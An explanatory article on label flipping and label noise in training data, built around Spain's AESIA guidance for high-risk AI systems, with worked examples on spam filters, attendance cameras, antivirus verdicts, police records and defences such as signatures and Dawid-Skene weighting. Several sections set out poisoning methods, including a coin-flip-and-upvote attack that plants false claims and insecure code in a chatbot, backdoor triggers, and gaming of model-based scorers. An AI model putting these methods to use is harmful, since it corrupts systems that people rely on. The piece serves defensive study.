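# Label flipping in training data from unsecured sources, and what it means for high-risk AI systems

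## What a label flip is

Many AI systems learn from examples that somebody has labelled with an answer, such as "spam" on an email or an employee's name on a photograph. A label flip replaces a correct label with a wrong one and leaves the example itself unchanged. Flipping labels on purpose to change what a model learns is called a label-flipping attack. It is one form of data poisoning, the general name for tampering with training data for that purpose. Wrong labels also arise without an attacker, and researchers use "label noise" for wrong labels of any origin.

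Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), covers label flipping in a cybersecurity guide for companies that build or use high-risk AI systems. These are systems in the categories on which the EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its strictest duties short of a ban. A companion guide of worked examples (AESIA, 2025) describes systems that record attendance at work, influence promotions, decide on social benefits, dose insulin and estimate whether a complaint to the police is false.

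### Learning from labelled examples

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) divides supervised learning into two stages. In the training stage, an algorithm receives labelled examples and produces a model. In the deployment stage, the model predicts labels for new, unlabelled examples. If the possible labels form a fixed list, the model is called a classifier.

An algorithm cannot work with an email or a face as such. Engineers first turn each example into features, which are numbers that describe it: how many suspicious words an email contains, say, or a few hundred measurements that a neural network computes from a photograph. Training then searches for the model whose predictions fit the labels with the lowest loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the two:

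$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

$x_i$ stands for the features of example $i$, $y_i$ for its recorded label, $f_\theta$ for the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the penalty on a single prediction. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so if $y_i$ is wrong, the formula penalizes a correct prediction and training pushes the model towards the error.

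A trained classifier divides the space of possible features into regions, one or more for each label. The border between regions is the decision boundary, and training determines its position.

Developers usually split their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model on the training data, compare versions and settings on the validation data, and hold back the test data until the end to estimate how often the model will make mistakes on new examples. The split reveals when a model has only memorised its training examples. It gives little protection against wrong labels when one supplier labelled all three parts, because a model that has learned the supplier's mistakes will score well on a test that contains the same mistakes.

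### One flip among ten emails

In a simple example, ten emails lie on a line at positions 1 to 10, according to how many suspicious words each contains. The five at 1 to 5 are legitimate, and the five at 6 to 10 are spam. The classifier is a single cut across the line, and every email to the right of the cut goes to the junk folder. The loss is the number of emails on the wrong side. Any cut between 5 and 6 makes no mistakes, so the algorithm takes the midpoint, 5.5.

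Now somebody changes the label of the email at 5 to "spam". The email still has five suspicious words. A cut at 5.5 now makes one mistake by the recorded labels, while a cut at 4.5 makes none, so the boundary moves to 4.5. The filter then discards every legitimate email with five suspicious words. This problem doesn't show up in the training figures, because the loss is still zero.

If we flip the label of the email at 1 instead, the cut at 5.5 again makes one mistake, but this time every other cut makes more. The boundary therefore does not move.

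That result depends on the loss. Suppose the algorithm codes "legitimate" as −1 and "spam" as +1, fits a line to those values by least squares, and puts the boundary where the line crosses zero. With clean labels, the boundary is again 5.5. Flipping the email at 5 moves it to about 4.81, and flipping the email at 1 moves it to about 4.47. The flip at 1, which was harmless under the first rule, now moves the boundary more than the flip at 5 does, because squared penalties give outlying points more pull.

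In all of these cases, the flip rate (the share of training labels that are wrong) is 10%. The flip rate does not measure how much damage those labels cause.

### The definition in the Spanish guide

AESIA's cybersecurity guide, revised on 10 December 2025, is not legally binding. Its glossary entry on label flipping starts with the usual definition, that an attacker may have altered the labels in part of the training set. AESIA adds two conditions: the data come from unsecured sources, and the developer has no other way to obtain them. The entry does not define "unsecured", but a workable reading is that the developer can neither control nor verify the honesty and accuracy of the labels' supplier. The second condition explains why the developer does not simply drop such a supplier.

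Neither condition is part of the flip itself. A wrong label in a well-guarded company database has the same effect on a model as a wrong label from an anonymous contractor. NIST's online glossary entry for *label flipping* mentions no source and describes an attack in which "an adversary is restricted to changing the training labels". That wording is better for telling attacks apart, though the Spanish one is more useful to a company deciding when to worry.

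For high-risk systems, the agency widens the entry. According to AESIA's Spanish version, which is clearer here than the English translation, providers should take the concept into account even where the wrong labels arose naturally or without ill intent, if they could affect the system's performance. Strictly speaking, a clerk who typed the wrong label at the first attempt never changed one. But the mistake still puts a wrong label in the training set, as an attack does, and both count towards the flip rate.

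The phrase about performance sets a condition that is easy to meet, which is sensible because a provider usually cannot tell before training which wrong labels will be harmless, like the flip at position 1. The phrase is also vague, because the glossary entry does not specify whether performance means average accuracy or accuracy for each person. Suppose a system always misidentifies one of 500 employees, who all pass the cameras equally often. Its average accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, but that employee's record of hours is wrong every day.

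The guide uses "label flipping" inconsistently in two places. Its table of security controls recommends a nearest-neighbour method for correcting suspicious labels and calls it "label flipping techniques", so it uses the same term for the attack and the remedy. The glossary entry expressly includes unintentional changes, but the chapter on data security refers readers to a separate data guide for those. A provider who read only the chapter could conclude that accidental errors are someone else's responsibility.

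### The attendance system

AESIA illustrates the attack with a system that recognises employees. Cameras or biometric sensors capture people as they enter and leave the workplace, without any action on their part. According to AESIA's guide of examples, the system reads the whole face, compares it with identities registered earlier, and logs the time of entry or exit. The employer uses the log to monitor hours worked. The agency classes the system as high-risk under point 1(a) of the AI Act's Annex III, in the biometrics section.

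In AESIA's example, the developer trains, validates and tests the model on employees' biometric data. The risk analysis identifies a user who might maliciously alter the labels to tie his own data to other employees. The example leaves open whose photographs he would relabel. He could put a colleague's name on genuine photographs of himself, so that the model learns to log the colleague when the user walks in. Or he could put his own name on genuine photographs of the colleague, so that the model learns to log the user when the colleague walks in, even if the user is at home.

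The example fits the glossary's conditions only loosely, because an employer can get the data another way, by photographing its staff again under supervision. A system like this also stores names in two places, the training set and the register of identities. The attack in the example changes the labels in the training set. Swapping two names in the register would cause the same confusion, but that would be ordinary database tampering, with no learning involved.

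### Neighbouring attacks

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, the examples, or both. A well-known attack on spam filters worked through the examples alone. As NIST recounts, researchers in 2008 wrote spam emails that contained long runs of words common in legitimate mail. These emails were correctly labeled as spam, but the filter came to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate mail. The flip at position 5 causes the same harm.

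In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains one technique for images. The attacker makes small changes to a picture of one class until its features, as the model computes them, lie close to those of a chosen target picture from another class. A person who looks at the altered picture still sees that its label is right, but a model trained on it puts the target in the wrong class. Checking labels against pictures works for label flipping but would not find this attack. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that the altered pictures show none of the strange artefacts that might warn the victim.

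A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. In the basic version, the attacker adds the trigger to ordinary images and gives them a wrong label. The model learns to rely on the trigger and behaves normally without it. In one demonstration that Goldblum and colleagues cite, a pair of glasses changed the identity that a simplified face-recognition system assigned. A typical backdoor attack therefore uses wrong labels, but it also alters the examples, and the attacker must be able to present the trigger later. The design team in AESIA's attendance example treats the two threats separately. It looks for triggers with STRIP, which perturbs data in a controlled way and checks how the results vary, and it also decides to protect the system against label flipping. This is sound, because a plain photograph with the wrong name on it contains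 no trigger for STRIP to find. The two categories can overlap, though, as Zhao and colleagues also list FLIP, a method that plants a backdoor through the labels alone.

Evasion attacks try to deceive a model with misleading inputs while it is in use, without changing the model or its training data. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. When such an attack stops, the system works as well as it did before, but a model trained on flipped labels keeps making errors until someone retrains or replaces it.

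In the attendance system the attacks would look like this:

| Attack | Photograph in the training set | Name on it | At the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Genuine | Wrong | The system logs the wrong person, with no disguise needed |
| Clean-label poisoning | Subtly altered | Right | The system misidentifies one chosen person |
| Typical backdoor | Carries a trigger, such as a certain pair of glasses | Wrong | The system errs when someone wears the glasses |
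| Deceptive input | Genuine | Right | Someone wears a mask or holds up a colleague's picture |

NIST's glossary describes label flipping as changing labels, but its taxonomy also counts attackers who insert new examples with wrong labels. An employee who uploads an extra photograph of himself under a colleague's name changes no existing record. The training set still ends up with the same fault, a genuine example with the wrong label, so it makes sense to count this as a flip. He needs permission to add records rather than to edit existing ones.

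### Two hard cases

A label can be flipped only if the example has one correct label, and some examples do not. Suppose a camera catches two employees going through a door side by side, but the file has room for only one name. Either name is defensible, so choosing one over the other is not a flip. A photograph of an identical twin, by contrast, has one correct label, even if it is hard to determine. Labels that record a judgement are often more like the first case, since two fair-minded managers may disagree about whether an employee deserves promotion without either being wrong.

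An attacker can exploit borderline cases, where more than one label is defensible. A manager who favours his friends in every such case shifts the decision boundary, yet each label he enters is defensible, so by a strict count the flip rate is zero. The glossary defines label flipping in terms of altered labels, which does not clearly cover him. Developers can partly address this problem if they collect several opinions on each example, record the split of votes instead of a single answer, and look for labellers whose borderline decisions all lean one way.

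The other difficulty is that a correct label can become wrong over time. The guide's second running example, a system that decides on public aid, learns from ten years of past decisions to grant or refuse it. Suppose the government has since raised the income limit. A refusal from the first year was correct when it was made, and the unaltered record would still match the paper file. But the system has to judge applications under today's rules, so the label is now wrong for training and has the same effect on the model as a malicious flip would.

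A correct label can therefore become wrong over time, so it is most useful to compare labels with the answers the system should give at the time of use. By this standard, the outdated refusals count towards the flip rate even though no attack caused them, and they fall under AESIA's clause on errors of natural origin. An old photograph of an employee who has since grown a beard does not count, because the photograph is outdated but the name on it is still correct.

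## Sources of labels that the developer does not control

To help decide whether a source of labels is unsecured, a developer can ask who can write a label, how much effort or money it takes to write a false one, and whether anyone can check the label later.

More people can often write labels than the developer expects. They include the contractor's subcontractors, the clerk with access to the database and, for some systems, anyone who opens a free account. AESIA asks providers to identify their system's assets and actors and to link them, and the label file is a good asset to start with.

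An attacker who supplies false labels spends money and effort and risks getting caught. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, assume that this burden is the same for every flip. This simplifies the mathematics, but the real burden varies. The first false report requires an account, while later ones require little more until somebody closes the account or limits its reports. Supplying false labels can even be profitable, since an annotator who earns a fixed sum per item makes more money per hour by clicking without looking.

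Checking a label later requires the example itself and a way to find the right answer without relying on the original supplier. If either is missing, a wrong label can stay in the training set permanently.

| Source | Who can write a label | Cost of a false label | Can anyone check it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Anyone with an account | A click, plus the price of extra accounts | Yes, if the company kept the item and may read it |
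| Paid annotators | The contractor's staff | Often less effort than a true label | Yes, by paying a second annotator |
| Antivirus verdicts | Security companies and, indirectly, anyone who uploads a file | Low for a company that copies its rivals | Yes, by analysing the file |
| Administrative records | Officials and clerks | Risk of discipline | Only if the underlying file survives |
| Participants in federated learning | Each participant, for its own data | Almost nothing | Not by the developer |
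| Language models | The model and, indirectly, its provider and the authors of the texts it reads | Almost nothing | Yes, on a sample |

### Reports from users

Email providers let users mark a message as spam, or as not spam if the filter wrongly put it in the junk folder. If the provider retrains its filter on these reports, each report is a label. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker then needs only an account that the same filter protects to submit false labels. They also mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asked users to validate its decisions.

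*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. Bursztein counts at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and supports the count with a chart. He worked on Google's defences against abuse, so he was well placed to see the attempts. He does not give the number of false reports or say whether the filter let more spam through as a result.

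To limit campaigns of false reports, Bursztein advises that no small group of users or internet addresses should account for a large part of the training data, and that each further report from the same user can carry less weight. These limits make an attack more expensive but still possible, because attackers can buy accounts and addresses on underground forums. He therefore also recommends comparing each new filter with the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages. These two checks can reveal a damaged filter, but they do not identify the false reports.

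Users can also attack by reporting legitimate content as abusive. Bursztein recalls that in 2017 a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake feedback, since attackers have boosted other people's content to get those people penalised. In the attendance system, too, a colleague who gains working hours from a mislabelled photograph may know nothing about it.

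### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Companies that run chatbots let users click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. Some later use these votes for preference tuning, a stage of training that makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant a false claim in a model by voting. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer.

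The attacker gets around this by telling the model to flip a coin. On heads, it should answer that a wag is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails, that a wag is not a recognised species. The attacker upvotes the first answer, which is false, and downvotes the second, which is true. The model gives the false answer about half the time, which is often enough for the attacker to reward it and still leaves room for training to make it more likely.

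Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection that stood in for ordinary feedback. Before tuning, the model chose the false claim about wags in 5% of multiple-choice trials. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63% to around 60%.

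With false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. It was still 73% when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1% of the total. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, so a company with many honest users cannot rely on their ratings alone to outweigh those of a few dishonest users.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. For wags and false headlines, it went back to its original answers in runs with 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them the attacker's, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure programming was easier to induce. With 200 poisoned ratings, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier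 to make a model more likely to produce something it has already learned than to teach it a new "fact" that contradicts what it has learned.

The tuning method also seems to matter. The results above come from KTO, which learns from single votes. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They call these effects comparable to KTO, but both are far below the 51% reported above. They did not attack a commercial chatbot, whose provider may filter feedback in ways outsiders cannot see.

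*Every Thumbs-Up Can Become a Training Label* (Ivezic, 2026) calls this attack label flipping, but the term only partly fits. The vote is a label, but the attacker also writes the prompt and so helps shape the example. It is also debatable whether the vote is wrong. The user asked for one of two sentences and got one, so a reviewer who read only that conversation could reasonably find the upvote fair. The harm comes later, when the tuned model repeats the claim to people who sincerely ask about wags. Checking votes one by one could therefore miss the attack.

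### Antivirus verdicts

Companies that build malware detectors need labels for more files than their analysts can examine. One source is VirusTotal, a Google service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products and shares the verdicts. If 15 products flag a file as malicious, that looks like strong evidence, provided their verdicts are independent.

Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, recounts an experiment by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then created 20 harmless files and added false detections for ten of them. According to the company, up to 14 other vendors had copied its false detections within ten days. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable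 shortcuts* (2010) notes that several of these vendors flagged only one or two files. The blog belongs to ESET, a competitor that was not among the 14. Both experiments were label flips in the strict sense, because the files were harmless and only the verdict was false.

KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports a similar test by Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor. According to Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, the company sent testing laboratories clean files with small modifications and told them that the files were clean. Seven products flagged the files. A week later half of all products did, although Dr.Web itself had never flagged them. If Sharov's account is right, an ordinary mistake spread by copying, and no one needed to plant a false verdict.

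Vendors had a reason to copy their rivals' labels, even false ones. Laboratories that compare antivirus products sometimes use hundreds of thousands of files and can verify only some of them. Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, explained in 2010 that the laboratories classify the rest partly by other scanners' results. A product that correctly passes a clean file can therefore lose marks if its rivals flag it.

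In August 2015, Reuters reported a more serious accusation from two anonymous former Kaspersky employees. They said the company had secretly induced rivals to flag harmless files for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. They said its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, in part to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software. In one technique they described, engineers added bad code to an important and widely used file and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival's system would flag the doctored file and could then flag the clean original, which looked almost the same.

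Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and blamed "disgruntled ex-employees". It acknowledged the 2010 experiment, which it had made public at the time, and said an unknown party had attacked Kaspersky itself in 2012. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab (2015) repeated the denial and questioned whether the emails were genuine.

There is better evidence that the attacks happened than of who carried them out. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013) describe an attack on Microsoft, their employer. On 6 March 2013, somebody fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of known detection patterns. The next day, the company's antivirus software wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a utility program, affecting hundreds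 of thousands of customers. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to this incident, and its two sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

The Microsoft attacker supplied misleading files that led Microsoft's own system to assign the wrong labels, much as in clean-label poisoning, without writing any labels himself. Developers should therefore check both who can write a label and who can influence the people or programs that write it.

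### Annotators, officials and language models

A company that hires annotators has more control over its labels than one that depends on the public. It can require accuracy in the contract and, because it still has the examples, pay someone else to relabel some of them. Ivezic recommends recording which contractor and which annotator labelled each batch, so that the company can isolate one person's work and re-check it. He also suggests inserting a few deliberate flips to see whether the review process catches them. With these measures, a contractor may no longer count as an unsecured source.

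Labels are harder to secure when they come from somebody who wants the model to fail. Xiao and colleagues give the example of websites that recruit paid workers for malicious campaigns, such as spam on social networks. Classifiers that detect these campaigns learn from data collected on the same websites, so the websites' administrators can pollute the training set.

Administrative records can contain false labels, although the risk seems lower. The public-aid system in AESIA's guide learns from past decisions, which only officials can enter, and an official who enters a false one risks disciplinary action. Officials may still distort records for reasons unrelated to AI. Appeals will tend to correct wrong refusals and leave wrong approvals in the data, because people have little reason to appeal when an office grants them too much aid.

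Developers increasingly use language models to label data, for example to judge which of two answers is better. The developer can check a sample by hand, but the model's errors differ from those of a group of human labelers. If the model misapplies an instruction, it may mislabel every example of the same kind, and running it three times does not produce three independent labels. The provider can also change the model between batches.

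Whoever writes a text can also influence its label. Ivezic cites BITE, a 2026 method that adjusts an answer's style to exploit known biases in the models that score it. By his account, it raised scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale and succeeded more than 65% of the time. He advises developers not to use a language model as their only labeller, and to compare its labels regularly with a sample that people have labelled.

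### Federated learning

In federated learning, the examples never reach the developer. A central server sends the current model to the participants, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each participant trains the model on its own examples and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes, updates the model and starts another round. This helps keep the data private, but it also prevents the developer from checking the labels against the examples.

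AESIA mentions federated learning as a setting in which attackers can tamper with a model's parameters directly. A participant can also do damage while following the protocol exactly, simply by training on flipped labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, describe the attacker's reach with two numbers. He has access to a share $k$ of all examples and flips the labels on a share $b$ of those, so the overall flip rate is

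$$\rho = k\,b$$

An attacker who flips 5% of the labels in a dataset might flip half the labels in a tenth of the data, or a tenth of the labels in half the data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi find that the wider access can do more harm, at least when the attacker can see the model's parameters in every round. This is probably because the attacker has more labels to choose from and can flip the most damaging ones. Developers of any system therefore have a reason to limit how many records each person can edit, even if nobody is likely to change more than a few.

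### When there is no other way to obtain the data

AESIA's glossary refers to data that the developer cannot obtain in any other way. A developer who claims this may mean that getting the data elsewhere would be impossible, unlawful or too expensive.

A developer cannot get a label from another source if only one person knows the answer. For example, only the recipient knows whether she wanted a newsletter that the spam filter put in her junk folder. The problem is harder for the police-complaint system in AESIA's examples, because sometimes only the people present know whether a complaint was true. Investigators can look for more evidence, but they will not always find any.

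Another source may exist that the developer cannot lawfully use. For example, a hospital may have files that would confirm a diagnosis, but confidentiality rules prevent it from sharing them. If the rules allow the hospital's own doctors to read the files, the developer can still ask for a second doctor to relabel a sample and report only the rate of disagreement.

If another source is available but expensive, the developer still has a choice, like the employer in the attendance example. The antivirus companies also had a choice, since they could do more than copy their competitors' verdicts. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that a vendor that analyses every file itself would never fall for such tests, but that some successful vendors had not invested in the necessary staff and technology. After the attacks, according to Reuters, security companies became less willing to trust their competitors'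 verdicts and spent more on weeding out errors. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, said that four years of bad samples stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine, though the attackers may have stopped for reasons of their own.

A developer has no choice of source only when the alternatives are impossible or illegal, and even then it can build a narrower system, or none. A developer with a tight budget can buy fewer labels of better quality, or keep the cheap source and check a random sample. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the probability that a sample of 100 contains at least one of them is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99%. If only 0.1% are wrong, the same sample misses all of them about nine times out of ten. A small sample will therefore usually expose a careless supplier but miss an attacker who needs only a few flips.

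Developers may easily mistake an expensive change of data supplier for an impossible one, because the question arises late. AESIA addresses its guide to systems that are already in operation or have reached at least technology readiness level 6, roughly the stage of a working prototype tested in realistic conditions. By then the developer has usually collected its data, and a supplier that was once one option among several can seem like the only one.

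Read literally, the condition would also exclude a company that uses an unsecured source to save money, since that company has another way to obtain the data. Yet its labels are no more reliable than those of a company with no alternative, so it makes more sense to read the condition as describing when the problem is hardest to avoid.

### What signatures can secure

Some flips happen after an honest labeller has finished, when an insider or intruder edits the label file. Cryptography can help detect these edits. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered even slightly. A digital signature on the fingerprint shows who approved the file.

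Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, applies this to a system that recognises vehicles by sound. Dahme, a partner at the venture-capital firm Hack VC, computes a fingerprint for each recording together with its label:

$$m_i=\text{SHA-256}\big(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i^{\text{wav}} \,\|\, h_i^{\text{feat}}\big)$$

The formula joins the recording's identifier, its label $y_i$ and the hashes of its sound file and features, then hashes the result to produce a fingerprint. The program hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. If somebody changes "truck" to "car" on one recording, the root no longer matches the signed copy, and the training program stops before it loads the data. Verifying a single record takes only around 14 hashes in a tree of about 9,600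 recordings, the size of Dahme's dataset.

Signatures can show that a label has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that it was ever true. Dahme therefore goes too far in concluding that such measures are the only reliable defence, even against the threats he considers. His list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation company, which could flip the labels before signing them. The signature would be valid and the root would match. Ivezic, in his criticism of blockchain schemes, describes the result as a permanent, signed record of a flipped label.

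If each annotator signs each label when entering it, the developer can later trace every label to a person. If an annotator turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove all of that person's labels and retrain the model.

### Several labellers for each item

To learn whether a label was true in the first place, a developer can ask several people to label the same item. The simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. Suppose that there are two possible labels and that three annotators, working independently, are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

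$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Three honest annotators do better than one. But if one of the three always votes for the wrong label, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time. A single honest annotator, who is right 80% of the time, would do better. With five annotators, one of whom always votes for the wrong label, the majority is right about 82% of the time, which is barely better than one honest annotator and costs five times as much.

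A majority vote gives everyone the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each labeller is. For each labeller $k$, their model has a table of probabilities $\pi^{(k)}_{j,l}$, the chance that this labeller answers $l$ when the truth is $j$. If $p_j$ is the share of items whose true label is $j$, and labeller $k$ answers $l_k$, then

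$$P(\text{truth}=j\mid \text{answers})\;\propto\; p_j\prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{j,\,l_k}$$

The algorithm usually starts from the majority vote. It measures how often each labeller disagrees with the current best guess, uses those error rates to recompute the probable true labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

For example, three people check whether photographs show a certain employee, and half of the photographs do. Ana is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. On one photograph, Ana answers yes and the other two answer no, so a majority vote gives no. In the Dawid-Skene model, the weight for yes is $0.95\times0.4\times0.4=0.152$ and the weight for no is $0.05\times0.6\times0.6=0.018$, so the probability of yes is about 89%.

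The model can find out that Ana is the reliable one without knowing any true answers. If two people are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and make their mistakes independently, the rate $r$ at which they agree satisfies

$$2r-1=(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

Ana agrees with Ben 59% of the time and with Carla 59% of the time, while Ben and Carla agree 52% of the time. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives $(2a-1)^2=0.81$, so $a$ is 0.95 if Ana does better than chance.

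This works only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. Suppose Carla copies Ben. The two now agree 100% of the time, and the same calculation gives them both an estimated accuracy of 100% and Ana only 59%. The antivirus experiments exposed the same weakness, because vendors that repeated Kaspersky's false verdict appeared to confirm it independently.

A patient attacker can also exploit the weights on his own. He labels almost every item honestly, so that the model rates him at, say, 99%, and then lies about one photograph. Two honest annotators with ratings of 80% both answer yes, and he answers no. The weights are $0.8\times0.8\times0.01=0.0064$ for yes and $0.2\times0.2\times0.99=0.0396$ for no, so the model accepts his answer, giving it a probability of about 86%. A plain majority vote would have rejected it. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) develops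 an attack on the Dawid-Skene model along these lines, in which malicious workers hide their behaviour while doing as much damage as possible.

Developers can make collusion harder by assigning items at random, keeping annotators from seeing each other's answers, and recruiting them through different companies. They should also look for pairs of annotators who make the same unusual mistakes, and limit how much weight any one annotator's labels carry.

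Many unsecured sources have no second labeller. In a private conversation, for example, only one user sees the chatbot's answer, so nobody else votes on it. Ivezic recommends giving a sample of every batch to independent annotators and measuring how often they disagree. To catch the coin-flip attack, those annotators would have to judge whether the answer is true as well as whether it followed the user's instructions.

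## Malicious, self-interested and accidental label errors

The intent behind a label error doesn't affect what a training algorithm learns from it, because the algorithm has no record of why anyone entered a label. If an attacker and a tired clerk make exactly the same mistakes in two copies of a file, the algorithm will learn the same thing from both.

Intent affects which labels end up wrong. A clerk's typing errors fall more or less anywhere, while an attacker puts errors where they do the most damage. Other people falsify records for their own benefit. A police commander might do so to make his crime figures fall, without knowing that a model will later be trained on his reports. European law treats errors and attacks separately, but in both cases a developer has to ask which examples have the wrong labels.

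### Four patterns of label noise

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past inspections. Some of those results are wrong because an inspector overlooked a smuggler's stash, or found contraband that somebody had hidden in an innocent traveller's luggage. If every traveller is equally likely to be mislabelled, the label noise is uniform.

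Customs inspectors probably miss hidden goods more often than they wrongly accuse innocent travellers. The label noise is then class-dependent, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the true label. If inspectors also search families less thoroughly than people travelling alone, the noise is input-dependent, because the chance of a wrong label also depends on the features of the example. Smugglers who bring their children are then more likely to be mislabelled as innocent than those who travel alone.

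Label noise is adversarial if an attacker chooses the wrong labels to damage the model. The attacker's choices don't follow a fixed probability, so researchers usually assume a limit on the number of flips and that the attacker makes the most damaging ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial noise with "benign" noise, which affects all examples in the same way.

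A short calculation shows why the pattern matters. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that a case with features $x$ truly deserves the label "yes". Let $r_1$ be the share of true yeses that somebody recorded as "no", and $r_0$ the share of true noes recorded as "yes". The share of such cases with a recorded "yes" is then

$$q(x)=(1-r_1)\,p(x)+r_0\,\big(1-p(x)\big)$$

Given enough data, a flexible classifier learns $q(x)$ and predicts "yes" wherever $q(x)$ is above one half. Under uniform noise, both error rates equal $r$, and the formula becomes $q(x)=r+(1-2r)\,p(x)$. If $r$ is below one half, $q(x)$ is above one half exactly when $p(x)$ is, so the noise does not move the decision boundary.

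Class-dependent noise can move the decision boundary. Suppose 30% of true yeses are labelled "no" and no true noes are labelled "yes". If $p(x)$ is the true chance of "yes", the chance of a "yes" label is $q(x)=0.7\,p(x)$, and the classifier answers "yes" only if the true chance is above 71%. Every case between 50% and 71% gets the wrong answer, and more data will not help. Input-dependent noise can leave the boundary right almost everywhere but wrong for one kind of case.

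### Records falsified with no model in mind

Some American police forces use predictive policing systems, which analyse past data to estimate where crimes will happen or who will be involved. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) collected evidence that police manipulated such data for their own reasons. More than a hundred retired New York captains and higher-ranking officers said in a survey that pressure to reduce crime every year led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. Some officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses.

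These practices damage the data in different ways. An officer who records a serious crime as a minor one flips a label. If a victim never files a complaint, the data contains no example of the crime, so there is no label to correct. Planted drugs produce a false record with consistent paperwork, so a second reviewer who reads the file will probably confirm the label.

Richardson and colleagues studied thirteen jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the system. In most places, police forces and vendors disclosed too little to show whether the system used that data. Chicago is the exception, since its system took in such data directly.

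There are better figures on the flips themselves for Los Angeles. *LAPD Misclassified Nearly 1,200 Crimes*, a Los Angeles Times investigation, found that the city's police recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year to September 2013, including hundreds of stabbings, beatings and robberies. Nearly all the misclassified crimes were aggravated assaults. According to Westside Today's *14,000 serious assaults misclassified as minor offenses by LAPD*, the newspaper later estimated that there were about 14,000 such errors between 2005 and autumn 2012, and found that serious assaults were 16% more frequent than the police had reported.

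The newspaper rarely found errors in the other direction, according to KCRW's *LAPD Misclassifying Violent Crimes*, so the noise was class-dependent. If we ignore the few opposite errors, the police mislabeled about 14% of serious assaults (0.16 divided by 1.16) and hardly any minor ones. A check of overall accuracy could easily have missed this. LAPD (2014) said it had given the newspaper access to over 94,000 crime records. If all 1,200 errors came from those records, the overall flip rate was only 1.3%.

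KCRW takes the one-sided errors as a sign that the police wanted the city to look safer than it was. NationofChange's *LAPD Admits to Underreporting Serious Assaults* (2015) likewise reports that several current and retired officers blamed constant pressure from division captains to meet crime-reduction goals.

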